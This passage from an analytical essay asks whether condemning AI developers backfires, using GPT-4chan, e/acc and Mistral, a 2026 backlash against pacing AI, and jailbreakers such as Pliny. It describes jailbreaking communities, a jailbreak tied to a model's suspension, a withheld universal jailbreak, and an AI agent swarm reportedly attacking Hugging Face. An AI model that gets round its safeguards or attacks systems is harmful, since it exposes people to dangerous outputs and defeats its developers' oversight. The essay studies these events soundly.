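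Users pointed out that it made no sense to leave the model open while Hugging Face finished the restriction. Staff in Paris rushed out a first version of the restriction, and on 7 June Delangue announced that it was live in a tweet quoted by Fortune (2022). The company soon disabled access altogether. Fortune had reported the closure by 10 June, at least 11 days before Liang and Reich circulated their letter, so the letter cannot have caused it.

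The earlier objections probably did. They were public and some were harsh, but in the most effective ones, critics asked Hugging Face for something specific that it was already building. As with Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, critics had more influence over the company that a developer relied on than over the developer himself. Hugging Face had gained a way to restrict access to a model without deleting it, but in 2026 it still had to decide when to restrict uncensored models this way.

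The model kept circulating after access to it was closed. Several people had put copies elsewhere and shared them on Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's chat server. When a researcher complained on Hugging Face that the restriction had locked him out, another user directed him to a copy.

### The letter and Kilcher's replies

Liang, a computer scientist, and Reich, a political scientist, both at Stanford, wrote that AI researchers had no agreed norms for releasing language models responsibly, but thought it essential for researchers to condemn clearly irresponsible conduct. They accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as to detect it, but objected to Kilcher using the model to deceptively post thousands of hateful messages on a board that people had linked to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. They wrote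 that "his actions deserve censure", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. The 360 signatories included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff at Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

By the time they signed the letter, the bots had stopped posting and Hugging Face had closed the model's page, so the letter could only influence what Kilcher or other developers did next. That is a reasonable purpose for people who want to establish a norm, but its success is hard to judge because nobody can count the developers who read the letter and quietly abandoned a similar idea.

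Kilcher had answered his critics before the letter appeared. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that people on the board expected bots and foul language. He repeatedly asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that people could not already cause with older models or a list of swear words. He also pointed out that he had not published the bots' code. Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that a ready-made model and instructions for running it would still save a malicious person several steps. Vee (2022) likewise points out in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce more such language.

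In these replies Kilcher mostly denied having hurt anyone, and did not claim that hurting people was admirable. Strangers sent Oakden-Rayner transphobic abuse after the exchange with Kilcher, and he condemned it. He therefore resembles Cohen's gang boys less than the delinquents described by Sykes and Matza, who make excuses for breaking a rule they broadly accept. But he also seems to have enjoyed the reaction. On 7 June he tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to a well-known internet prank.

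Some people who did not defend the experiment still disliked the letter. The AI researcher Dustin Tran objected to a collective condemnation of one person. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* opened by complaining that a letter against a single independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The signatories did have more power than Kilcher, since many worked for the largest companies in the field and he had no large laboratory behind him. They mostly attacked his conduct, but they named him throughout the letter and asked for his censure. Snyder and Terman would expect this to cause more resentment than a statement about the practice of releasing undisclosed bots.

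### Who gained from the condemnation

When Kurenkov wrote his account, the video had 143,000 views and 6,600 likes, and was Kilcher's fifth most watched. Kilcher ran no advertisements on it, so he earned nothing directly from those views, though a larger audience is valuable to anyone who makes videos for a living. Users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum generally supported him. One supporter on Twitter hoped that "safety people" would not bully independent researchers into silence. Kurenkov read messages on Kilcher's chat server and found that Kilcher had to some extent expected AI ethics researchers to react badly.

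So Kilcher probably expected some reward for provoking them. It is much less clear how much of his audience came from the condemnation. He already had a large following, and a video about a bot posting on 4chan would have attracted viewers without his critics. Over 1,000 of the model's roughly 1,400 downloads had happened by 6 June, the day Oakden-Rayner posted a long criticism on Twitter and the wider argument began, so the video is the best explanation for most of the downloads. Later downloads are a poor guide to demand, because Hugging Face restricted access on 7 June and nobody counted the copies elsewhere.

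A few of the people who wanted the model commented in the discussion on Hugging Face. One was glad to have got it running before "the arbiters of morality" removed it, and another praised it for upsetting liberals. The user who had copied the files told the second commenter that making the matter political was unhelpful. He had preserved the model because he thought people should be allowed to have it. At least one person in KCramer's thread therefore enjoyed the critics' anger, but the user who copied the files acted on a principle much like that of the programmers who republished DeCSS.

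Criticizing Kilcher hurt Oakden-Rayner more than it hurt him, at least in the first week. Critics who expect a lot of abuse may keep quiet next time, which would weaken a norm even if the developer had accepted the criticism.

None of this establishes that the condemnation backfired. GPT-4chan was a single stunt, so there is no earlier rate of such releases to compare with later ones. A later developer who trains a model on 4chan may be copying an idea from a popular video. His release would be evidence of backfire only if the condemnation, rather than the video, had attracted him to the idea.

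### A request nobody made

Leahy asked his critics to prove him wrong, and they had 25 days between his announcement and his deadline to do so. Kilcher had already finished his experiment when he presented it, so he could not have satisfied his critics by agreeing to wait. He could have apologised or withdrawn the model, but that would have meant admitting fault in front of a large audience, while Leahy only had to say that an argument had convinced him.

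The two men also cared about different people's opinions. Leahy admired the institute that Buck worked for. Kilcher had criticised AI ethics researchers for years, and some of his followers despised them, so a rebuke from Oakden-Rayner was unlikely to lower his standing with his viewers. The letter came from a broader group, including many of the kind of scientists whose papers Kilcher explains in his videos, so it might have affected him more, but we can't tell from his replies to Oakden-Rayner how he took it.

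Critics also choose their tone partly in response to how the developer has behaved. Clark and his colleagues telephoned someone who had invited objections, while Liang and Reich denounced someone who had dismissed objections and joked about it. Even if every developer who got a telephone call held back and every developer who got a letter did not, the first group may have been easier to persuade. Isolating the effect of tone would require comparing developers with similar plans and temperaments whom critics approached differently, and Leahy and Kilcher differed in nearly everything.

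The sequence of events shows that condemnation did not provoke either man's original plan. Leahy was reacting to a company's secrecy, and Kilcher released his model before the public criticism began, although he may have looked forward to the criticism.

At one point, somebody could have tried Clark's approach on Kilcher. According to Lewis Tunstall, who worked at Hugging Face, Kilcher contacted the company before he uploaded the model, when the company's system for restricting access was not ready. Tunstall wrote a few days later that they probably should have asked him to delay the release until it was. Kilcher had spent about three months on the project and might have refused. But the request would have been private and come from people whose help he wanted, and he could have accepted it without losing face or giving up his video.

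## Accelerationists: from praise for Mistral's first model to the backlash of September 2026

Kilcher's supporters enjoyed seeing him annoy AI ethicists, but little united them beyond his videos. Effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want people to develop AI as fast as possible with few restraints, have a name, slang of their own and a published list of enemies. If condemnation from safety advocates raises anyone's status, we would expect to see it among them.

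### A movement named after its opponents

A few pseudonymous Twitter users started e/acc, or effective accelerationism, in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty, but TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* explains that many of the movement's thinkers now worry more about threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. Accelerationists instead expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, so they think the harm comes from delay. One of their slogans is "Accelerate or die", according to Adevărul's *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității. Când progresul devine dogmă*, a Romanian opinion article.

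Accelerationists separate members from outsiders largely with two words. "Based" is internet slang describing someone who does what he thinks is right without caring who disapproves. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down, and it echoes "incel". Calling a release "based" makes the most sense when somebody objects to it, so the objection becomes part of the compliment. This resembles the reversed standards of the gang boys Albert Cohen described.

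But the founders chose their name before they had faced much condemnation. In early 2022 few people outside the field had heard of language models, and ChatGPT did not exist. The founders were mocking effective altruism, a rival that was rich and influential at the time. Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) presents accelerationism as an "overdue corrective to years of doom and gloom" in Silicon Valley. If that is right, accelerationists were reacting to a general mood more than to anyone's attempt to shame them.

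Members also risked little. German teenagers hid their far-right codes from teachers, but some of the best-known technology investors put "e/acc" beside their own names on Twitter. One of them was Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In a section headed "The Enemy", he wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and listed existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, and "trust and safety" among them. He condemned advocates of caution at least as harshly as they condemned him, arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that letting people die for lack of an AI that someone had blocked was a form of murder.

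The manifesto ended with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism, which included the account of Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous founder of e/acc. This greatly raised his standing, and it came from a billionaire who shared his views, without anyone having to denounce him first.

Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who had started a company to build computer chips for AI. Supporters complained that the magazine had violated his privacy. Verdon kept promoting e/acc under both names, even though he had investors and employees to lose, and soon explained it on a popular podcast. The article probably made him better known. His response doesn't show that disapproval made him bolder, because investors in AI hardware had little reason to mind his opinions.

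### Mistral's unmoderated model

Accelerationists celebrated in late September 2023 when Mistral, a French start-up founded by former Google and Meta employees, released its first model, Mistral 7B. The company tweeted only a link to a torrent, a file that users share directly between their own computers. Nobody can remove such a file from circulation while anyone is still sharing it.

The harshest coverage was 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, which drew on the outlet's own tests and on 178 questions and answers compiled by the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger. It reported that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing, explain how to bring back racial segregation, and give instructions for suicide or for killing one's wife. The model's refusals were inconsistent, as it refused to help a man beat his wife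 but answered a question about attacking a woman in the street.

Röttger's complaint was narrower than the headline. Mistral had not mentioned safety in its announcement, so either it had run no safety tests or it had decided not to publish the results. He thought a well-funded company should be open about this, and should have said so if it meant to share an unmoderated model. Mistral had also presented its model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety as a main aim.

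Many accelerationists on Twitter called the release "based", admiring it for the same omission that critics condemned. 404 Media doesn't establish whether the praise or the criticism came first, so some admirers may have praised the torrent link before they had heard of Röttger.

Mistral behaved much less defiantly than its fans. At some point after Röttger tweeted examples of the answers, it added a statement to the release page admitting that the model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and saying it looked forward to working with others to make the model respect guardrails. A company that wanted the esteem of people who despise guardrails would have had no reason to write this. In a technical paper that October, Mistral described an optional instruction to behave safely and reported that the model, when given it, refused all 175 harmful requests in a test. Röttger had asked for disclosure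 and got some of it. Mistral may have been planning the safeguard anyway, since many business customers want one.

Mistral kept the provocative style. In December it released its next model, Mixtral, through another bare torrent link, and days later it announced a €385 million investment led by Andreessen Horowitz. The criticism therefore didn't change how Mistral released models, but on this evidence it didn't backfire either, because Mistral had chosen the method before anyone objected. Commercial motives explain the choice well. A new company competing with OpenAI needed programmers' attention, and giving away a good model in an unusual way got it. Mistral also gave a principled reason, writing that open development was the best way to "fight censorship and bias".

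### September 2026

Three years after Mistral's first model, accelerationists had allies in the White House, and some of the companies they admired were asking for restraint. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter about AI systems that develop other AI systems. The letter asked the government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development, as quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

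On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he left two months before he would have received his shares. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts this at 28 times the figure for an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI.

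Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and let outside evaluators monitor it. He feared that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours.

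President Trump replied two days later. According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. While Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used in AI, was recording a podcast, Trump phoned him, and the two agreed there was too much alarm. Vice-President JD Vance said it felt odd that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them and compared it to "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*.

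Some of the replies tried to make caution shameful. Trump mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*. On 16 September, an account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). A few anonymous accounts had defined themselves against effective altruism as a joke four years earlier, and officials were now defining the whole country that way, though most Americans had probably never heard of the movement.

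### The people who were condemned agreed

After Coxon condemned OpenAI and Anthropic, the heads of both companies called for slower development, whereas reactance theory predicts that people under pressure will resist. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, went further. He estimated that, unless governments or companies act, there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years.

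Agreeing with his critic required little of Amodei, though. paddo points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei compared outside evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf objects that banks obey regulators because the government can punish them.

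Several critics thought a slowdown would suit the leading companies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the call for one might be sincere but thought the companies could use the time. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, argued in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that new models cost billions of dollars to train, that most business customers don't use the best ones, and that regulation could hurt the open-weight and Chinese rivals that undercut the leaders' prices. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *AI #191*, by thezvi, describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker, which makes the critics' suspicion harder to dismiss.

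The angriest replies came from people Coxon had not accused of anything. Huang, Andreessen and Trump don't run either of the two companies in his thread. They could still have felt reactance, since people resent seeing others lose a freedom, and Amodei was proposing limits that might later apply to everyone. But they were objecting to a possible rule, and condemnation may have mattered mainly because it made the rule more likely.

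### Whether safety advocates provoked the backlash

The newsletter Dossier, which is hostile to AI safety advocates, argues that they brought the backlash on themselves. It claims they worked for years with little resistance, then "overplayed their hand" by campaigning to slow AI down. In its view, the campaign "has backfired" by uniting the Trump administration, business leaders and ordinary citizens against them.

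Some earlier evidence supports this. In 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, and at first withheld it from the public. A few weeks later, Dean wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that denying the danger might finally be over as a strategy among policymakers. David Sacks, previously Trump's AI adviser, seemed to accept that companies should release such models in stages. If officials were moving towards caution in the spring but calling the risk a hoax in September, Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay are obvious candidates for what changed their tone.

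The claim that safety advocates had met little resistance is wrong. Andreessen published his manifesto almost three years before Coxon resigned. He also founded Leading the Future, a political fund that backs AI-friendly candidates and opposes those who want regulation, with his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Dossier itself mentions that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had warned Congress in recent months against broad restrictions on open-weight models. These companies had reasons to oppose regulation that were unrelated to Coxon.

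The campaign also won support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, appeared together to demand restrictions on AI. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says safety advocates had hesitated to build a mass movement because it might be destructive. She was surprised when the left overcame its distrust of the advocates. *AI #189*, an October issue of the newsletter thezvi, called Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead a new AI task force "a great relief", which suggests that the administration's appointments were less hostile than its posts.

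Organised opposition is different from backfire, and none of these writers names a developer who released a more dangerous model because of the campaign.

### Johnston's evidence of an industry campaign

Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that scrutinises AI companies, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He then identified dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

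Each line of attack predated September but spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, three political groups including Leading the Future, and the All-In podcast, which itself has ties to the White House. He argues that people who accused safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign were taking part in something similar.

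This is good evidence that people with money at stake were prominent in the backlash, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Suppose 50 professional commentators each post 100 hostile tweets in a month, while 50,000 ordinary users post one each. The professionals write only about 9 per cent of the total, but anyone looking for the most active accounts will find them first. Johnston also found heavy posting that industry money can't easily explain, by people with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think the companies exaggerate AI's dangers to advertise it.

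The spike doesn't show whether the hostility was paid for either, because a paid campaign would respond to a thread with 169 million views just as quickly as angry volunteers would. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably drew attention to METR, which Amodei wanted as an outside monitor. If so, some of the hostility was a response to a proposal for oversight, regardless of who had condemned whom.

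Sacks made the opposite accusation on All-In. *Follow the Power*, from Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that takes his side, reports that three professional safety advocates shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes, and that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted. It traces funding for some of these advocates' organisations to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, but admits that no document shows him directing a post. This evidence has the same weakness as Johnston's, because people who share a funder often share opinions. Someone probably briefed the newspaper in advance, but a few early shares can't account for the thread's 123 million views in a day.

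The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay made regulation look much more likely, and a political organisation that already existed to fight regulation responded, along with many people who were just annoyed. On this account, the backlash was mainly counter-mobilisation. Safety advocates provoked it in the sense that it would have been smaller if nobody had listened to them, but a polite proposal that attracted as much attention might have provoked it too.

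The employees' letter is a rough comparison because it made a similar request without accusing anyone of gambling with lives. Johnston's lines of attack spiked only after Coxon's thread. The accusation may have made the difference, but the thread also reached far more people outside the industry, which could explain the whole contrast.

### Disagreement without a backlash

Some opponents of pacing would probably have objected however politely anyone suggested it. The debate centres on whether AI will soon improve itself so fast that people lose control, a scenario often called an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against one happening soon, including a September essay by the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes more money and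 computing power. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which new ideas in AI research become harder to find.

Their arguments concern evidence, and whether they are sound doesn't depend on who condemned whom. They also have serious opponents. METR examined private data from Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress.

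Not all accelerationists oppose a slower pace. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the essayist Rao (2026) states his case in the subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying, meaning that people who work carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes. On this reasoning, someone who wants advanced AI as soon as possible could still support a measured pace.

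Rao doesn't share the alarm of the people he partly agrees with. In *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026) he compares panic about AI to mercantilism, the economic thinking that came before capitalism. Mercantilists thought wealth consisted mainly of land, crops and precious metals, so one country could grow richer only by taking from another. They had not yet seen that people could create wealth. Rao thinks people who panic about AI make the same mistake about intelligence.

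In the slang of 2023, Rao would be a "decel" because he wants to slow down. His position shows that someone who favours acceleration can also accept pacing if given a reason that fits their own aims. Buck persuaded Leahy similarly, by appealing to something Leahy already cared about. Rao is only one writer, and nobody has shown that he changed other accelerationists' minds.

TPR distinguishes e/acc from its political allies on the "tech right", who want fast development mainly so that America can beat China. A nationalist might accept a slowdown that also bound China, but someone who thinks any delay leads to deaths would not. Party loyalty is another possible explanation, since some of Trump's supporters may have rejected the warnings about AI because he did. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* reports that he blamed what he called the AI hoax on "Radical Left Dumocrats" and likened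 it to global warming. The safety advocate thezvi thinks opponents attack effective altruism precisely to create "negative polarization", in which people adopt a view because the other side rejects it.

### How to tell the motives apart

Johnston's records of how often each account posted about each topic each day could help show who turned hostile first. If it was accounts with no ties to the industry, and the connected ones followed, then Coxon provoked anger that professionals amplified. If the connected accounts led and the others repeated their phrases, the campaign created much of the anger. Daily totals may be too coarse to show the order, since the thread spread within hours, but the tweets have exact timestamps.

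If financial interests drive opposition, the pattern should be different. Opposition should be strongest among those who would lose most from a rule, begin before anyone condemns them, and fade if the rule exempts them. Nvidia's position fits, because slower development could mean fewer chips sold. OpenAI fits less well, because Altman endorsed pacing while Brockman, who works for the same company, had helped found a political fund that fights regulation, though Altman may have expected nothing to come of his endorsement.

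Sincere sceptics should change their minds when the evidence changes. If measurements showed AI carrying out month-long research projects alone, Naam would have to revise his argument, but a chip-maker would still have an interest in selling chips. Reactance should grow when critics sound more controlling or contemptuous, regardless of the evidence or the money at stake. It should also be stronger when the critic is a rival, as Terman found with governments.

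An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show one group of developers a proposal for slower releases, a second group the same proposal with a denunciation of reckless developers, and a third group neither. If the second group opposed the proposal more than the first, the denunciation caused the difference. Most studies of reactance lack the third group, which would show whether the denunciation was worse than saying nothing.

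Evidence about opinions would still not settle whether condemnation backfires, because a developer can call a release "based" without ever releasing a model. A better test would compare developers who had "e/acc" in their profiles before September 2026 with similar developers who did not, and count how many models without safeguards each group released before and after Coxon's thread. If the gap between the groups widened, condemnation might be the cause, but the comparison could not separate its effect from that of the president's encouragement.

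## Jailbreakers: from public defiance to withholding a discovery

Jailbreakers get a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike someone who just calls a release "based", they have to produce a result, which other people can judge by reading it. Many jailbreaks break a rule, because developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers. Yet few people have tried to shame jailbreakers, and AI companies have worked with some of them. Their community therefore shows how much esteem defiance can earn when hardly anyone condemns it.

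### What jailbreakers admire

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into misbehaving. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each of them to suggest others. Participants included employees of Microsoft and Google and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into categories, but mostly avoided counting how many people held each view.

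The research was not designed to measure status, but speed clearly mattered in the community it describes. People exposed flaws within hours of each launch by a big company. Developers then changed their models, so a jailbreak that worked one day might fail the next. Everyone gets access to a new model at about the same time, which makes it easy to see who was first to find a flaw.

Breaking a harder target should also bring more credit. 0DIN, which offers a tool for testing models against known attacks, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished. Still, anyone who broke Fable 5 in its first days could claim a rare feat, and Anthropic had made that claim more impressive by advertising how strong its safeguards were.

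Jailbreakers also enjoy style. Some called their prompts "spells" and the models "demons", which one participant thought kept people from believing their own hype. They were also careful about credit, and a blogger who had collected many early jailbreaks insisted that most were other people's work. Another participant estimated that the active core was a dozen people on Twitter, few enough for everyone to know who had thought of what. Someone who kept a good jailbreak private would have missed the credit for it and the ideas that others built on it.

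The best-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, speaks of "liberating" a model when he gets past its safeguards. This language treats the refusals a company builds into its model as a kind of captivity and gives the jailbreaker a cause, much as the belief that code is speech did for older hackers. But not everyone in the interviews saw themselves as rescuers. Interviewees most often compared the model to a fortress they were trying to get into. One talked of subjugating the models, then asked the researchers not to attribute the remark to him.

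### How many motives need a critic

Most of the 28 jailbreakers Inie and colleagues studied did it in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" The researchers sorted their motives into curiosity, fun, concern about harm, professional gain and social credit.

None of these motives requires anyone to disapprove. People can be curious about a model just because it behaves unpredictably. The fun often depends on the model refusing, because getting past the refusal is the game, but jailbreakers can treat a refusal as a puzzle without feeling rebuked. Those who want professional gain need an employer, and one participant said he wanted somebody to hire him. Those who want social credit need an audience, which outrage could enlarge. But the example quoted is a viral tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury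 Tales*, which seems unlikely to have offended anyone.

The jailbreakers who were concerned about harm were also condemning others. The blogger wanted to stop OpenAI's Sam Altman and other people from thinking that Altman had his models under control. To the blogger, a successful jailbreak was evidence against a company he considered reckless.

Reactance may still have played a part, since a refusal blocks something the user wants. The researchers labelled some remarks "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but left both labels uncategorised rather than counting them as motives.

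Only one participant, the same blogger, described any negative feedback, and he had received it once. Someone had told him that by publicising jailbreaks he was turning them into a craze. He did not suggest that the complaint had spurred him on.

The interviews are good evidence that jailbreaking became popular without condemnation. They can't show whether condemnation would have made it more popular, because ChatGPT was only weeks old and critics had barely had time to organise. The sample leaves out people who keep their jailbreaks private, some of whom may have criminal aims, and participants had little reason to admit to worse motives. The researchers also invited one interviewee to help analyse the data, which may have improved their understanding of the community and made their account of it more favourable.

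### Pliny's reputation

Pliny, who is anonymous, began publishing jailbreaks after several companies ignored his private warnings, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), which draws on a report in *Time*. He now runs a chat server where more than 20,000 members develop new jailbreaks together. He says he wants people to understand the risks before malicious users exploit them.

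Another researcher's experience makes this story believable, even though it is flattering. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence in October 2025 that a jailbreak could get its model to give step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and he got only an automated reply.

Pliny has also had support from people who disagree with each other about AI safety. The accelerationist Marc Andreessen gave him money, and OpenAI worked with him on strengthening its safeguards. He seems to be respected for his skill by the people who build the safeguards he breaks. If his standing depended on contempt from the companies he attacks, working with OpenAI should have damaged it. Howard Becker's account of deviance, in which the label shuts a person out of respectable work, doesn't fit him.

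### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Less than 48 hours after Fable 5's release, Infobae reports, Pliny announced on X that he had got past its protections.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) adds that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter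 amid fears that Russian or Chinese military intelligence could use the models.

0DIN blamed Pliny, calling his viral jailbreak the "proximate cause" of the suspension and arguing that the publicity had brought the model to a regulator's attention. The timing is consistent with this, since he posted a day or two before the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, which does not mention Pliny. It traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

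Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound minor, but much less reason to invent a role for Amazon, a partner in its security work, when it could have blamed an anonymous man on X. It had also spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. 0DIN inferred the cause from the order of events while promoting its own discovery of 11 other jailbreaks. Pliny's post may have added to the alarm in Washington, but there is no first-hand evidence that it caused the order.

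Officials may have cared about more than the jailbreak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be "an attitude fix", so that nobody felt dismissed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it stopped more harmless requests too.

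### The technique he kept back

In July 2026 Pliny said he had a general jailbreaking technique but would withhold it for a period of responsible disclosure, because he feared "more model bans". Responsible disclosure is a computer security custom in which someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and allows time for a repair before publishing. No one has independently confirmed that the technique works as he claimed. It is also unclear how his followers reacted to the decision, or whether he has since published the technique.

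The suspension of Fable 5, which had followed a jailbreak and ended only weeks before, is almost certainly one of the bans he had in mind. He may also have been thinking of GPT-5.6, since AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government restricted access to that model too. If he believed, as 0DIN did, that his own post had caused everyone to lose access to Fable 5, he had a strong reason to be careful the next time. On Anthropic's account he would have been wrong about his post, because the Amazon researchers' jailbreak led to the suspension, but he could still have concluded correctly that a jailbreak can get a model banned.

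A jailbreak did not always lead to a ban, though. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in the week of 11 July that Washington had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same issue reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had within hours found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request.

Pliny may have accepted a safety norm. He used the security profession's term for what he was doing, and if *Time*'s story is right, he had tried private warnings before he published anything. On this view, in July he returned to an old habit that he had dropped because the companies didn't answer. But the reason he gave for waiting was that governments might ban models, not that somebody might use the technique to hurt people. Someone who had accepted the norm for its own sake would also delay publication when no ban was likely.

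Fear of losing access fits his words better. A jailbreaker needs models to break, and the June order took Fable 5 away from him, his followers and everybody else. Waiting could protect more of his freedom than the angry release that reactance theory might predict, because he might have lost the next model too if he had released the jailbreak. If this was his motive, we would expect him to keep publishing minor jailbreaks that no government would notice, and to release the general one once the danger of a ban had passed.

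Neither explanation accounts for his public announcement. Someone who only wanted to avoid a ban could have reported the technique privately, since a public claim to have a general jailbreak might alarm a regulator. The announcement let him take credit for a discovery that nobody could test. Connor Leahy had noticed a similar mystique around GPT-2. Withholding a jailbreak may bring more prestige than publishing one in a community where hundreds of people have already published, especially if members believe the discoverer could release it whenever he liked.

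Pliny may also have had innocent reasons for the announcement. His followers expected a jailbreak after each launch and might have wondered why none came, and publicity could push companies to fix the flaw. Claiming a secret technique also brings prestige only to someone with a record. Pliny had several years of public successes, but a newcomer who made the same claim would probably get no credit. Even Pliny could not do this many times before people began to ask for proof.

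Fear of losing access is the best-supported explanation for the delay, mainly because it is the one he gave, and prestige probably helps explain why he made it public. Shame had little to do with either, since nobody had persuaded him that jailbreaking was wrong. The government had withdrawn something he wanted by punishing a company and its customers, most of whom had never jailbroken anything. The threat of losing access would have little effect on someone who works with open-weight models he has already downloaded.

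His restraint may also have done little to protect the models, because others could probably find what he held back, as with Leahy's copy of GPT-2. Amazon's researchers, 0DIN and the British institute had all found their own jailbreaks that summer. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

### Contests and bounties

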